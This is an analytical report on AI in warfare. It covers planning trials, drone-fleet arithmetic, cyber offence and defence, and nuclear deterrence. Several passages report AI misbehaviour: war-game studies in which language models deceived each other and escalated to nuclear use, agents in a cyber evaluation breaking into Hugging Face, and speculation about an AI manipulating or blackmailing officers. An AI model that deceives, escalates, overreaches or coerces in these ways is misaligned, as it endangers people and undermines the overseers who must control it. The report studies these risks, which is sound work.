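Few planning trials with today's AI have produced published measurements. The best-known programme is Thunderforge. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US military, awarded Scale AI a prototype contract for it (DefenseScoop, 2025). The system combines Scale AI's agents, language models from Microsoft and Lattice, Anduril's program for bringing together data from drones and other sensors. It is meant to help the US commands for the Pacific and Europe develop campaigns, allocate resources across a region and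 assess strategy (Defense One, 2025). The Pacific command planned to use it that summer in Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise against a simulated enemy (Defense One, *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise*, 2025).

*Breaking Defense Highlights Agentic AI for Faster Military Mission Planning* (2026) reports that planning teams with agentic AI completed mission analysis 36 per cent faster than control groups, with results at least as good. It attributes the test to "a leading defense research organization" without naming it or saying how many teams took part. It also reports that AI agents can build a simulation scenario in hours, a job that used to take specialist programmers weeks.

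Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, an advertisement for an electronic book, presents the 36 per cent figure as a cut in all "strategic and operational planning time". But the figure applies to mission analysis, which is only one step. If that step takes 12 of the 48 hours in the example above, cutting it by 36 per cent saves a little over four hours, which is useful but only 9 per cent of the planning time.

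In November 2025, US Space Command brought together more than 70 leaders to work on its campaign order for 2026. Four teams tried three AI tools, switched tools on the second day and checked the results themselves (Oxford, 2026, *US Space Command APEX summit explores AI for campaign planning*). The participants praised the exercise, but that doesn't show whether the plans were better than the ones they would have written without AI. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) begins its discussion with a 2025 experiment at Nellis Air Force Base in which an AI system built courses of action.

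CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* compared three designs for an AI-supported staff and found that the one it calls Adaptive performed best and coped best with disruption. Small, fast staffs also produced better options more quickly than large traditional ones. These results come from scenarios, so they depend on how realistic the scenarios were. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, caution that although the US Army has experimented with generative AI in planning for several years, nobody has explored its true effect on how officers think and decide. If officers accept the first plausible plan on the screen, a staff could work faster but produce worse plans.

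### Models that escalate

A planner can also harm the state that uses it by recommending too much force. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), language models ran rival countries in a simulated war game. All five models tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races and in rare cases used nuclear weapons.

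Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a similar test with newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). Three models played the leaders of opposing nuclear powers in a series of crises. They tried to deceive each other and reasoned about what the other side believed, both useful skills for a strategist. They also used nuclear weapons in nearly all the games, though rarely in a full strategic attack, and none ever chose to give way.

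No real cities are at risk in a game, and a model playing one may be imitating the fiction and strategic theory in its training data, so the studies don't show that an AI adviser would recommend nuclear war to a real president. But they do give staff a reason to check whether all the options an AI lists are more violent than necessary, and whether the list leaves out waiting, which a careful human planner would include.

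### Faster targeting in Iran

Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, said in March 2026 that AI tools were helping American forces in the war with Iran sift through vast amounts of data in seconds. The Week's *Does the Iran war mark the beginning of a new era* cites a Washington Post report that these tools included the Maven Smart System, used with Anthropic's Claude, and that this was Claude's first use in major war operations. Palantir's software can also rank targets and recommend weapons for them based on stockpiles and past performance. Craig Jones of Newcastle University says that AI lets the United States kill leaders and destroy missile forces at the same time, a process that once took days or weeks. These statements are good evidence that American forces used large models, but they include no measurements of the time saved.

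NDTV's *US Military Could Use AI Chatbots For War Planning, Palantir Demo Suggests* describes one of Palantir's sales demonstrations, in which an analyst asks a chatbot about unusual enemy activity. The chatbot suggests that the enemy unit may be an armoured battalion and proposes an air strike, long-range artillery or a ground team. After a commander chooses, it plots routes for the troops and assigns equipment to jam enemy communications. The demonstration shows what the software is designed to do, but commanders in Iran may have used it differently.

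Faster targeting did not end the fighting quickly. In late September, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute estimated in ChinaTalk's *Potemkin Pacific, Midterm Budget Woes* that about 40 per cent of the US Navy's ships at sea were in the Middle East, which left the American commander in the Pacific with little to fight with. An AI staff might take an hour to plan how to move those ships to Taiwan, but a voyage of 5,000 nautical miles at 20 knots would still take more than ten days.

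## Autonomous fleets: numbers, quality and replacement

An autonomous fleet is a large group of uncrewed aircraft, boats or ground vehicles that navigate and coordinate with little or no human piloting. It would let a country increase its fighting strength by building more vehicles, without training a pilot for each aircraft. AGI could design the vehicles and write their software, but a fleet also needs motors, batteries and explosives, and in a long war it needs new supplies of them every month.

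### Taking out the pilot

Drones have different degrees of autonomy. A pilot steers an ordinary attack drone by radio all the way to the target. A drone with terminal guidance flies the last stretch alone after a person has chosen the target. Scharre (2024), in *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*, describes a Ukrainian demonstration in which the pilot took his hands off the controls and the drone flew into its target. Its simple software just kept the same patch of pixels in the middle of the picture.

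The Mitchell Institute's *The Next Frontier: UAVs for Great Power Conflict* (2022) defines two higher degrees of autonomy: individual, in which one aircraft operates independently of a human, and collaborative, in which several aircraft do so while exchanging data to reach a common goal. Experts told the institute that aircraft able to work without a link to a human would have a major advantage in contested airspace, but in 2022 they weren't confident that the necessary AI was available. Aircraft that cooperate must communicate with each other, so an enemy could still disrupt the fleet by jamming.

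Replacing human pilots with AI saves training time. Russia planned to expand its drone forces from 101,000 to 165,500 troops during 2026, according to Ukrainian figures in Portal Obronny's *Bezzałogowy wyścig zbrojeń. Rosja planuje wyprodukować 7 mln dronów* (2026), and it cut operator training from three months to two to speed up the expansion. An air force could copy a trained AI pilot into all its aircraft within days.

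Removing the pilot also saves money. An uncrewed fighter needs no cockpit, ejection seat or life support, and an air force can store it for years like a missile. In their RAND study, Burdette and his co-authors estimate that a robotic fighter resembling the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would cost about a fifth as much as China's crewed J-20, ScienceBlog reports. Much of that difference is probably because the Valkyrie is smaller and simpler, so removing the pilot from a J-20 wouldn't save nearly as much.

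Commanders can also take bigger risks with uncrewed aircraft. A general who would never send a crew on a mission with a one-in-ten chance of returning might send a drone if it was cheap enough.

Autonomy would also make a drone less dependent on its radio link, but only if enough computing power fitted on board. *Drones and the Changing Character of War* (Davis, 2025) estimates that an Nvidia H100 and a spare battery would add about 1.5 kilograms to a drone, which could then run the chip for roughly ten seconds. An AGI that needed many such chips would have to stay in a data centre. It could write simpler software for the drones to carry, but they couldn't communicate with it while the enemy was jamming them.

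### 300 jets against 950 drones

During the First World War the British engineer Frederick Lanchester described how two forces wear each other down. If every unit can aim at any enemy unit, the losses are

dA/dt = −b × B

dB/dt = −a × A

Under Lanchester's square law, a × A² − b × B² stays constant throughout a battle, where A and B are the numbers on each side and a and b are how many enemies one unit destroys in a given time. A side's strength is therefore the quality of its units multiplied by the square of their number. Numbers are squared because a force that is twice as large does twice the damage and also takes twice as long to destroy.

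In the RAND study's example, 300 autonomous jets fight 950 simple enemy drones, and each jet is nine times as effective as a drone. The jets' strength is 9 × 300² = 810,000 and the drones' is 950² = 902,500, so the drones win. About 304 of them survive, the square root of the difference. Because the jets are outnumbered from the start, they never destroy nine drones for each jet lost. In the opening minutes they destroy only 2.8.

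Lanchester's linear law describes fighting in which units meet one at a time while the others wait. A force's strength is then proportional to its numbers rather than to their square. The jets' strength is 9 × 300 = 2,700 against 950, and 194 jets survive.

The square law matters for budgets because a side can offset a ninefold disadvantage in quality with only three times the numbers. If each jet costs 4.7 times as much as a drone, the 950 drones cost as much as 202 jets, so the winning side spends a third less than the losing side. But the RAND price comparison uses a crewed fighter, and an expensive uncrewed jet might cost less.

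Burdette and his co-authors take the ninefold figure from Germany's Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, against the American P-51 Mustang. They suggest it is about the largest advantage in quality that either side could expect against an equally sophisticated enemy. Vernon, in *Imagining the Drone Air Force*, writes that air forces more often win by 10 or 20 to one than fight evenly, and that the F-15 has shot down 104 aircraft without a loss. Those results also reflect better pilots, radar support and often weaker opponents, not just the aircraft. If AGI designed a jet 25 times as effective as a cheap drone, the drones would need to outnumber the jets five to one, slightly more than a price ratio of 4.7 would buy.

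A country with inferior aircraft can also close part of the gap in quality and make up the rest with numbers. The Strategist's *Geek of the week* illustrates this with an older RAND analysis in which American aircraft had a 27-to-1 advantage. By the square law, China would need 5.2 times as many aircraft to offset that advantage, or 3.7 times as many if it halved the gap in quality.

### Which law fits a real battle?

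The square law fits air combat poorly. Horwood, MacKay and Price tested it in *Concentration and Asymmetry in Air Combat*, using data from the Battle of Britain, the Pacific war, Korea and Vietnam. They estimated the exponent on each side's numbers, which would be 2 under the square law and 1 under the linear law. In the Battle of Britain it was 1.3 for the attacking Germans and 0.8 for the defending British. In the Pacific it was 1.3 for the Americans and 0.9 for the Japanese. Massing aircraft therefore helped the attackers a little and the defenders not at all. Some of the data combine many separate fights, which pushes the estimates towards 1, so the attackers' true exponent may have been higher.

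The result of the RAND example changes if numbers matter less than the square law assumes. For simplicity, each row of this table uses the same exponent for both sides.

| Power to which numbers count | Strength of 300 jets | Strength of 950 drones | Survivors | Drones needed to match the jets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (linear law) | 2,700 | 950 | 194 jets | 2,700 |
| 1.3 | 14,900 | 7,400 | 177 jets | 1,630 |
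| 2 (square law) | 810,000 | 902,500 | 304 drones | 900 |

If a jet costs 4.7 times as much as a drone, the money for 300 jets would buy 1,410 drones. That is more than enough under the square law, slightly too few with an exponent of 1.3, and about half the number needed under the linear law. The argument for large numbers of cheap aircraft therefore depends on the exponent, which nobody has measured for autonomous aircraft.

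Autonomy might bring air combat closer to the square law. Horwood and colleagues quote Nigel Ward, who commanded a British fighter squadron in the Falklands War. He argued that two fighters among 10 or 15 enemies could easily keep track of each other, while the larger group struggled to tell friend from foe. Aircraft that constantly shared their positions would have less trouble telling them apart, at least until the enemy jammed their links.

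On the ground, how much numbers matter depends on whether soldiers can see their targets. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) applies the square law to direct fire and a linear law to indirect fire, such as shelling an area. Drones let an army aim at individual targets far behind the front, so good intelligence fusion could make numbers matter more. Convincing decoys would have the opposite effect.

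Naval missile battles require a different model because a volley arrives all at once and the target can shoot some of it down. Suppose 20 small boats each fire four missiles at five warships, and each warship can stop 12 missiles. Of the 80 missiles, 20 get through, which is enough to sink all five warships if each sinks after four hits. If only 15 boats had fired, the warships would have stopped all 60 missiles. The naval researcher Wayne Hughes, who developed this kind of model, concluded that a weaker but dispersed fleet could destroy a stronger one by firing effectively first.

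Davis argues that attack drones work like missile volleys, so troops should stay dispersed while enemy drones can reach them and concentrate only for the moment of an assault. This comparison is a good reason to adjust the square law before applying it to cheap one-way drones. Lanchester's equations assume that a unit can attack another target after destroying the first, which a drone that destroys itself on its target can't do.

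Weapons range can matter as much as numbers. *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026) simulates one swarm attacking another. When the defenders' weapons had too short a range, the effect was the same as making the attacking swarm 10 to 100 times larger. This result applies only to the scenario the paper modelled.

Even perfect aircraft can lose to a larger force, because only some of them can fly at once and each carries few missiles. Navy Matters' *RAND Air Combat Report* (2014) describes a scenario over Taiwan in which every American long-range missile hit and every Chinese one missed, and China still overwhelmed the American force. Suppose 300 jets face 950 drones, and a third of the jets can be in the air at once, each with six missiles. Those 100 jets can destroy at most 600 drones before they have to return to reload, so at least 350 get through.

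Distance also reduces the number of aircraft over the battlefield. An aircraft that flies at 800 kilometres an hour for five hours can spend four of those hours over a battlefield 400 kilometres from its base, but only one if the base is 1,600 kilometres away. Keeping the same number overhead from the farther base takes at least four times as many aircraft. CSBA's *No Dominant Strategy* models this problem for American uncrewed combat aircraft in a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, using sortie rates for 25 operating sites. Bases close to the battle allow more sorties, but they are easier for Chinese missiles to reach.

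### Ten thousand drones a month

In a long war, the fleet size a country can sustain is its monthly production divided by its monthly loss rate. If a country builds 10,000 drones a month and loses 20 per cent of its stock each month, the stock settles at 50,000, because losses at that size are also 10,000 a month.

Suppose country A starts a war with 20,000 drones and builds 10,000 a month, while country B starts with 100,000 and builds 5,000 a month. If both lose 20 per cent of their drones each month, A has about 42,000 and B about 45,000 after six months. A overtakes B in the seventh month, and after a year it has about 48,000 to B's 30,000. But B starts with five times as many drones, and if a fleet's strength grows with the square of its numbers, as the square law suggests, B might win before A could build enough to catch up.

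Germany's defeat in the air shows how much replacement matters. In the first half of 1944, German forces destroyed 2,216 Allied aircraft by day over Germany and lost 2,010 of their own, according to Horwood and colleagues. Germany narrowly won these exchanges, but it was fighting on several fronts against enemies with growing resources. Its factories kept delivering aircraft, but it no longer had enough pilots or fuel to use them all. Autonomy would have solved the pilot shortage but not the fuel shortage.

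AGI could raise the sustainable size of a fleet without new factories. If better tactics and maintenance halved the monthly loss rate from 20 to 10 per cent, production of 10,000 drones a month would sustain a fleet of 100,000 instead of 50,000. If a software update raised the hit rate from 20 to 30 per cent, then as soon as it was installed, 50,000 drones would hit as many targets as 75,000 did before. AGI could also find design changes that simplified assembly, and direct robots on the production line.

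Parts, such as the scarce motor in the earlier drone example, would be harder to multiply. Forsal.pl's *Zbudują 7 mln dronów w rok. Ukraina rzuca wyzwanie Amerykanom* (2026) reports that Travis Metz, who runs the Pentagon's main drone-buying programme, told Reuters that the vast majority of the drones it had bought earlier probably contained Chinese motors. American rules updated in July 2026 bar competing companies from using Chinese brushless motors or battery packs. AGI could design a motor that used less scarce material, but someone would still have to mine the metals, wind the coils and build the plants that make explosives.

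A war can use up munitions faster than industry can replace them. Defense Daily's *Perennial Autonomy, Neros Take Top Spots In Drone Dominance Gauntlet II Competitions* reports a Congressional Budget Office estimate that the United States lost half to two-thirds of its missile interceptors in little more than a year from June 2025. Peter Layton of Griffith University, drawing on RAND research, writes that a long war could favour China because American industry couldn't quickly replace combat losses.

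### Millions of drones over Ukraine

The war in Ukraine provides the best evidence on fighting with large numbers of drones, though it concerns today's drones, which are mostly piloted by humans, and not AGI. Most are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft whose pilots see through an onboard camera. Ukraine's National Security and Defence Council claimed in January that more than 160 companies could make over 8 million FPV drones a year, and that these drones caused about 60 per cent of Russian losses, according to *Ukraine is capable of producing 8 million FPV drones per year* (2026).

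Ukraine's drone output depends on funding as well as factory capacity. In 24 Канал's *Украина планирует произвести 7 миллионов дронов в 2026 году* (2026), a Ukrainian major said that factories could make nearly 20,000 drones a day but that the money for the orders was uncertain. According to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026), the ministry said in October that deliveries to its procurement agency were almost 3.7 times as high as in the same period of 2025. A serviceman quoted in UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026) expected 8 to 9 million for the year. TechRadar's *L’Ukraine affiche une ambition gigantesque et veut devenir le premier fabricant mondial* reports that independent analysts put the total for aerial and naval drones at 5 to 6 million. The lower figure is probably safer, because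 Ukrainian officials are also asking allies to fund production.

Estimates for Russia are even less certain. Ukraine's defence ministry says Russia plans to make more than 7 million FPV drones in 2026, according to Portal Obronny, while Ukrainian intelligence puts Russian output at 1.2 to 1.8 million drones a year, according to TechRadar. Plans often exceed production, but a gap this large suggests the figures cover different things or one of them is wrong.

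Jamming has been the main obstacle for radio-controlled drones. One way around it is to control the drone through a fibre-optic cable that unwinds as it flies. Tech Times' *Pentagon FPV Attack Drone Orders Hit 20,000, Trail 30,000 Target* (2026) describes the Ukrainian-designed Shrike 10 Fiber, whose cable is up to 20 kilometres long. It sends no radio signals, so the enemy cannot jam it or detect it by radio. The drone won an American competition in early 2026, scoring 99.3 out of 100 to the runner-up's 87.5. It contains no advanced AI, but its cable provides one of the benefits people hope to get from autonomy, resistance to jamming, as long as the target is within the cable's reach.

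Other developers have added autonomy. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* reports that the Russian ZALA Z-16E reconnaissance drone can automatically detect, identify and track targets for Lancet attack drones. According to Portal Obronny, President Zelensky said that ground robots carried out more than 22,000 missions in the first three months of 2026, and that robots and drones captured a Russian position without infantry in April. These are a wartime leader's claims, and people may have steered many of the machines by remote control.

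### Orders and deliveries

The main American effort to catch up is Drone Dominance, a programme of competitions in which the best performers win production orders. The original plan was to buy 340,000 small attack drones by January 2028, starting with 30,000 at $5,000 each and ending with 150,000 at about $2,300 each, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Maps Major Drone Purchases*. dpa-AFX's *War Department Buys 30000 Drones, Ordering 60,000 More* reports that by June 2026 the Pentagon was aiming for more than 200,000 by 2027, at an eventual price of about $3,000 each.

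Deliveries began slowly. By early June, companies had shipped about 3,000 drones and the Pentagon had accepted 1,040 of them, according to Tech Times. Only Neros, a Californian company, had completed its order. At the rate of 20,000 a day that the Ukrainian major described, Ukraine could make 3,000 drones in under four hours. *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (Roblin, 2026), published in August, blamed the delays on missing parts. AGI could have eased that problem only partly.

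The second round of the Drone Dominance Program tested whether drones could find and hit targets 15 kilometres away or at close quarters, partly at night, with separate trials under electronic jamming (ExecutiveGov, *Drone Dominance Program Selects Top 5 for 60,000-Drone Order*). The Pentagon now plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*). It ordered 14,000 from Neros and 8,000 from Perennial Autonomy (Military Times, 2026, *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition*). Neros' drone can fly itself to a target, but an operator still has to choose it.

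Much of the equipment American forces have received is for defence. In November the Pentagon said it had delivered more than 1,300 attack drones, over 100 uncrewed boats and submarines, and more than 24,000 counter-drone systems to its Middle East command during 2026 (MeriTalk, *Pentagon Delivers Over 25,000 Drones, Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM*). That is about 18 counter-drone systems for every attack drone. A four-star Autonomous Warfare Command is due to begin operating by October 2027 (ExecutiveGov, *DRPM-UxS Fielded $782M in Drones, Counter-UAS to CENTCOM*, 2026).

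The United States plans far fewer large uncrewed combat aircraft. Live in the Future gives the target as more than 150 by the end of the decade and eventually 1,000. It also cites 24 wargames of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, in which American forces typically lost around 270 aircraft. A fleet of 150 would be too small to absorb such losses or to outnumber an opponent.

China displayed uncrewed combat aircraft and large uncrewed submarines at a military parade in September 2025, but the parade didn't show how many are in service, and Beijing publishes no comparable record of orders and deliveries. TechRadar puts Chinese drone production at about 2 million a year, mostly basic civilian models, though the factories could switch to military ones in a war.

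Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) argue in *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution* that large numbers of cheap uncrewed systems could help the United States deter or defeat a major power with bigger forces. China, which has over a quarter of world manufacturing, could also build them in large numbers. If numbers matter as much as the square law suggests, competing on mass production might suit China better than competing on aircraft quality.

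The United States would also have to resist making each drone more elaborate. CSIS's *Updating Augustine's Law* examines the long rise in the cost of fighter aircraft and what low-cost autonomous aircraft could change. It notes that NASA's cost model predicted the Falcon 9 rocket would cost almost $4 billion to develop, more than ten times what SpaceX spent. AGI might find similar savings in aircraft, but a military could easily lose them if it kept adding requirements.

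### Can the defence keep up?

Armies in Ukraine have responded to drones with new tactics as well as jamming and nets. Russian assault groups used to have dozens of people but now often have only a few, partly because large groups attract drones, according to UA.News. Both sides also build interceptors to chase the other's drones. In the first eight months of 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry approved 1,526 new models of weapons and equipment, or about six a day. Davis compares this contest to the Red Queen's race in *Through the Looking-Glass*, in which the runners must go as fast as they can just to stay in place.

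A believer in AGI could reply that the side that adapts faster still gains an advantage. Suppose an attacker needs three months to develop a new way past the enemy's defences, and the enemy needs three months to find a counter. The attacker then has a working method half the time. If AGI cuts the attacker's development time to one month, it has a working method for three months out of every four. If the defender gets similar AGI and also needs only a month, the share falls back to half, and both sides replace their equipment more often. The gain therefore depends on being ahead both in AI and in the ability to field new methods. In *Ukraine's Drone War*, Kasapoglu likewise lists industrial capacity and adaptable institutions among the requirements for fighting at the speed that the war in Ukraine is making normal.

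A military that adapts quickly benefits most from changes it can make in software. AGI might work out a new pattern of radio frequencies in minutes, and an army could send it to every connected drone the same night. A better antenna or camera reaches the fleet only as fast as factories can produce it. In the example of 50,000 drones and 10,000 new ones a month, about half the fleet would still have the old equipment three months after production switched to the new design. By then the enemy might have captured one of the new drones and begun work on a countermeasure.

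## Cyber attack, nuclear deterrence and the limits of coercion

Drone fleets usually wear an enemy down over months, which gives it time to adapt. Some strategists think AGI could instead produce a "wonder weapon" that disarmed a rival before it could respond. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls such inventions superweapons and distinguishes two levels of advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its rivals while leaving their nuclear deterrents intact, for example with a cyberattack that suddenly destroyed a country's critical infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would remove the nuclear deterrent as well, for example by revealing the position of every missile submarine. Both ideas are speculative and concern superintelligence rather than AGI.

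In Kreps and colleagues' volume, James Fearon warns that if analysts are free to imagine any weapon the laws of physics allow, they can't sensibly compare policies, because no defence would be enough. He suggests asking what even a superintelligence would struggle to do.

### Breaking in and shutting down

An attacker who breaks into a defence ministry's network can read its files and perhaps delete them, but the army can still fight. To disable a country, an attack would have to reach most of the systems its forces depend on, work on nearly all of them at about the same time, and keep them disabled until the attacker had taken advantage of it. Suppose a cyberattack disables a rival's military communications for six hours. Missiles could hit the rival's airfields in that time, but an invasion fleet that needed two days to cross the sea would arrive after communications had recovered.

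Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, observes that cyber weapons have almost always been used tactically, although officials and journalists have long expected them to have strategic effects. Attackers have struggled to predict what their operations would do, to work within complex secrecy rules and to find enough experts. He expects AI agents to help mainly with the shortage of experts. If a serious operation occupies 20 experts for a year, a cyber command with 1,000 experts can run 50 operations a year. The million top programmers that Mitre asked senators to imagine could run 50,000, but their commanders might still be unable to predict the combined effects.

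Weisiger notes that no cyberattack has ever disabled an adversary's whole society, even in Ukraine, where Russia had strong reasons to use every capability it had. That record is weaker evidence about AGI if the main obstacle was a shortage of experts, which AGI could relieve. He also argues that the most important systems can be "air-gapped", or kept physically separate from outside networks, and that AGI would have no reliable way around this. But people still operate these systems, and Fearon admits that he doesn't know what a state could do about an AI able to manipulate or blackmail the right officers, though he adds that the state might then have bigger problems than nuclear security.

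In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR found that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* notes that Hugging Face detected the intruders almost instantly, with the help of its own AI agents. The episode is evidence that both attackers and defenders are becoming more skilled, but it shows little about whether an AI could keep a country's air defences switched off during a war, when the operators would expect an attack and could fall back on radios and telephones.

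### Better code, and the wait for it

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict, nine that defenders do, and 48 other claims about such conflict. It then considered how AI might change each of them and found no single answer to which side would benefit, because AI would help attackers in some ways and defenders in others.

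In the long run, better software could favour defenders. Many break-ins exploit mistakes in code, and AGI could write code with far fewer of them. A program's owner can also search it for flaws before anyone else has a copy. AGI would help defenders most if it made software almost perfect, because an attacker may need only one flaw. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, all equally hard to find, and an attacker's AI finds 50. If the owner's AI has already fixed 90 per cent, about five of the attacker's 50 still work. If it has fixed 99.9 per cent, only one flaw is left, and the attacker has a 5 per cent chance of knowing it.

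In their RAND study of future warfare, Burdette and his co-authors recommend that the American military look for uses of AI that build on cyber resilience, the ability to keep working during an attack. Such uses would help even if software never became nearly perfect.

The Irregular Warfare Initiative article predicts that AI will give attackers opportunities in the short term and defenders the advantage in the long term. Attackers have the early opportunities partly because finding a flaw can be much quicker than repairing every machine that has it. AGI might find a mistake in a power station's control software in an afternoon, but the operator might have to wait months for a planned shutdown to fix it. Some old equipment can't be updated and has to be replaced.

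A lead in AI would matter most during this transition. Suppose two countries each have 10,000 vulnerable systems and can repair 500 a month, and one starts seven months before the other. When the leader finishes after 20 months, the follower still has 3,500 systems to repair. If both countries use the same software, publishing a fix for a flaw would protect the follower's systems too. Keeping the flaw secret would preserve a way to attack the follower but leave the leader's own hospitals and power stations exposed to anyone else who found it.

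Fearon thinks that if both sides had penetrated each other's military networks, neither could be confident that its own complex operations would work, which might slightly discourage them from starting a war. He is more worried about a state that could find every intruder in its own networks while disabling the enemy's networks. That state's conventional forces would be much stronger, at least for a while, though he doesn't know whether such a capability is realistic.

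### Ten submarines

Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first attack. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, describe three ways to undermine it. An attacker could destroy all the rival's nuclear weapons in what strategists call a "splendid first strike", block the order to retaliate, or shoot down the missiles the rival launches in response.

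The first way requires near-certainty against every weapon. Suppose a rival has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has a 90 per cent chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The attacker will find all ten only 35 per cent of the time (0.9^10). With a 99 per cent chance of finding each, it will find all ten 90 per cent of the time. Winter-Levy says that a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so even then the attacker would run a one-in-ten risk of losing many of its cities.

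Russia and China also have missiles in silos and on lorries. In this example the attacker is extremely good at destroying all three kinds of weapon, and the numbers are illustrative:

| Target | Chance of destroying each one | Chance of destroying all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 10 submarines | 99% | 90% |
| 100 mobile launchers | 99.9% | 90% |
| 300 silos | 99.9% | 74% |
| All 410 targets | | 61% |

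These calculations assume that successes and failures are independent. If a new type of sensor exposed either every submarine or none, a 90 per cent chance of finding one would also be a 90 per cent chance of finding all ten. A scientific breakthrough could therefore be more dangerous than the table suggests. But the rival might also have a single countermeasure that saved all its submarines, and the attacker might not know about it.

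An attacker couldn't rehearse destroying hundreds of enemy weapons at once. Its navy could practise finding its own submarines, but these might behave differently from the enemy's. It would need about 300 trials without a failure to be 95 per cent confident of finding a submarine at least 99 per cent of the time. Fearon doubts that even AGI could reliably estimate the attack's chance of success, because thousands of uncertain steps would have to work together for the first time. Lalwani asks whether a president would trust an AI's assessment of where all of China's nuclear weapons were.

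Blocking the order to retaliate would be hard too. Lalwani says American nuclear command and control includes more than 150 different systems, and that some command bunkers are 700 metres underground. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to make a difference here, possibly by delaying a response while other forces attacked. But an intruder would have to stay in the network undetected for a long time, and could test its methods only on a model of the system. Retaliation might not need an order. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister that may tell them to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead.

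Missile defence has to stop any weapons that survive an attack. If it stopped each of 100 incoming warheads 90 per cent of the time, ten would get through on average. For a 90 per cent chance of stopping all of them, it would have to stop each one 99.9 per cent of the time. Winter-Levy cites a possible American system costing about $3.5 trillion over 20 years that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

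Winter-Levy describes a long-standing school in American policy that sees a huge difference between losing two cities and losing 20, and therefore values weapons that could limit the damage. Most academic theorists think that stopping 90 per cent of Russian or Chinese warheads would be of little use, because the rest would still devastate the United States. On the damage-limitation view, AGI could matter a good deal even if it did not make a splendid first strike possible. A government that expected to lose two cities might threaten war more readily than one that expected to lose 20, though few leaders would knowingly accept either loss.

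### Could cheap engineering break deterrence?

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that the main obstacle to a disarming strike has been the expense of meeting all its requirements together, rather than physical impossibility. The attacker must prevent the rival from launching as soon as it detects the attack, destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and silos, and intercept any missiles that survive. The attacker's leaders must also overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons. By the mid-2030s, he writes, AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and manufacture, and a country with a large AI lead could build satellite networks, underwater drones and space-based interceptors on a scale that nobody can afford today.

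The argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, or how much one side must spend to neutralise each extra weapon the other side builds. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so the side building missiles has the advantage. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the advantage would shift to the defender.

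But the interceptor's price falls a hundredfold in that example, while Pimpale forecasts a tenfold fall. After a tenfold fall, the interceptor would cost $1 million, the same as the missile, and a missile that released even one convincing decoy would require a second interceptor.

Pimpale's evidence for the tenfold cut also looks thin. He examines two American rocket companies, which spend 28 to 48 per cent of their money on research and development and another 21 to 22 per cent on administration and sales. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by about 50 to 70 per cent. For a tenfold cut, production and materials costs would also have to fall by roughly two-thirds to four-fifths. Pimpale argues that components would become cheaper, because much of their price covers design and testing. He adds that defence products have extra costs for paperwork and security clearances,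 so AI might save more on them than on commercial rockets. Even so, a tenfold cut without better robots seems optimistic.

Pimpale's six requirements include political restraint, which he thinks AI-assisted research could weaken. More accurate missiles could use much smaller warheads, and he cites work suggesting that a disarming strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. Leaders might be more willing to consider such a strike, but they would still risk retaliation if it failed.

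A state that feared such a strike could respond with decoys, dispersal, more weapons or a higher state of alert. If the attacker had a 90 per cent chance of finding each submarine, doubling the fleet from ten to 20 would cut its chance of finding them all from 35 to 12 per cent. If it had a 99 per cent chance of finding each one, the same increase would cut its chance of finding them all from 90 to 82 per cent. Decoys would make it harder to tell which targets were real, as in the launcher example in the section on intelligence fusion. Fearon's volume mentions moving missile submarines into large lakes, where enemy navies couldn't follow. He also notes that Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences couldn't stop.

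Pimpale accepts that a larger arsenal would work in the short term, but expects it to fail later if a new silo costs more to build than to destroy. Winter-Levy and Lalwani are more optimistic, because many countermeasures need no advanced technology. A state can cover roads with netting, build dummy launchers or drive the real ones faster. The attacker has to overcome all these measures at once, because any one that works may be enough for the defender.

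Winter-Levy thinks the outcome depends mainly on how fast AI progress turns into a military advantage and how fast threatened states adapt. If the advantage comes faster, there could be a dangerous period before those states adapt. In a partial precedent, the US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines at times between the 1960s and 1980s, but never good enough for a first strike that would have eliminated the Soviet Union's ability to retaliate. Rivals would see thousands of new satellites and interceptors being deployed and have time to respond, but they might not notice if AI suddenly got much better at interpreting data that a state already collected.

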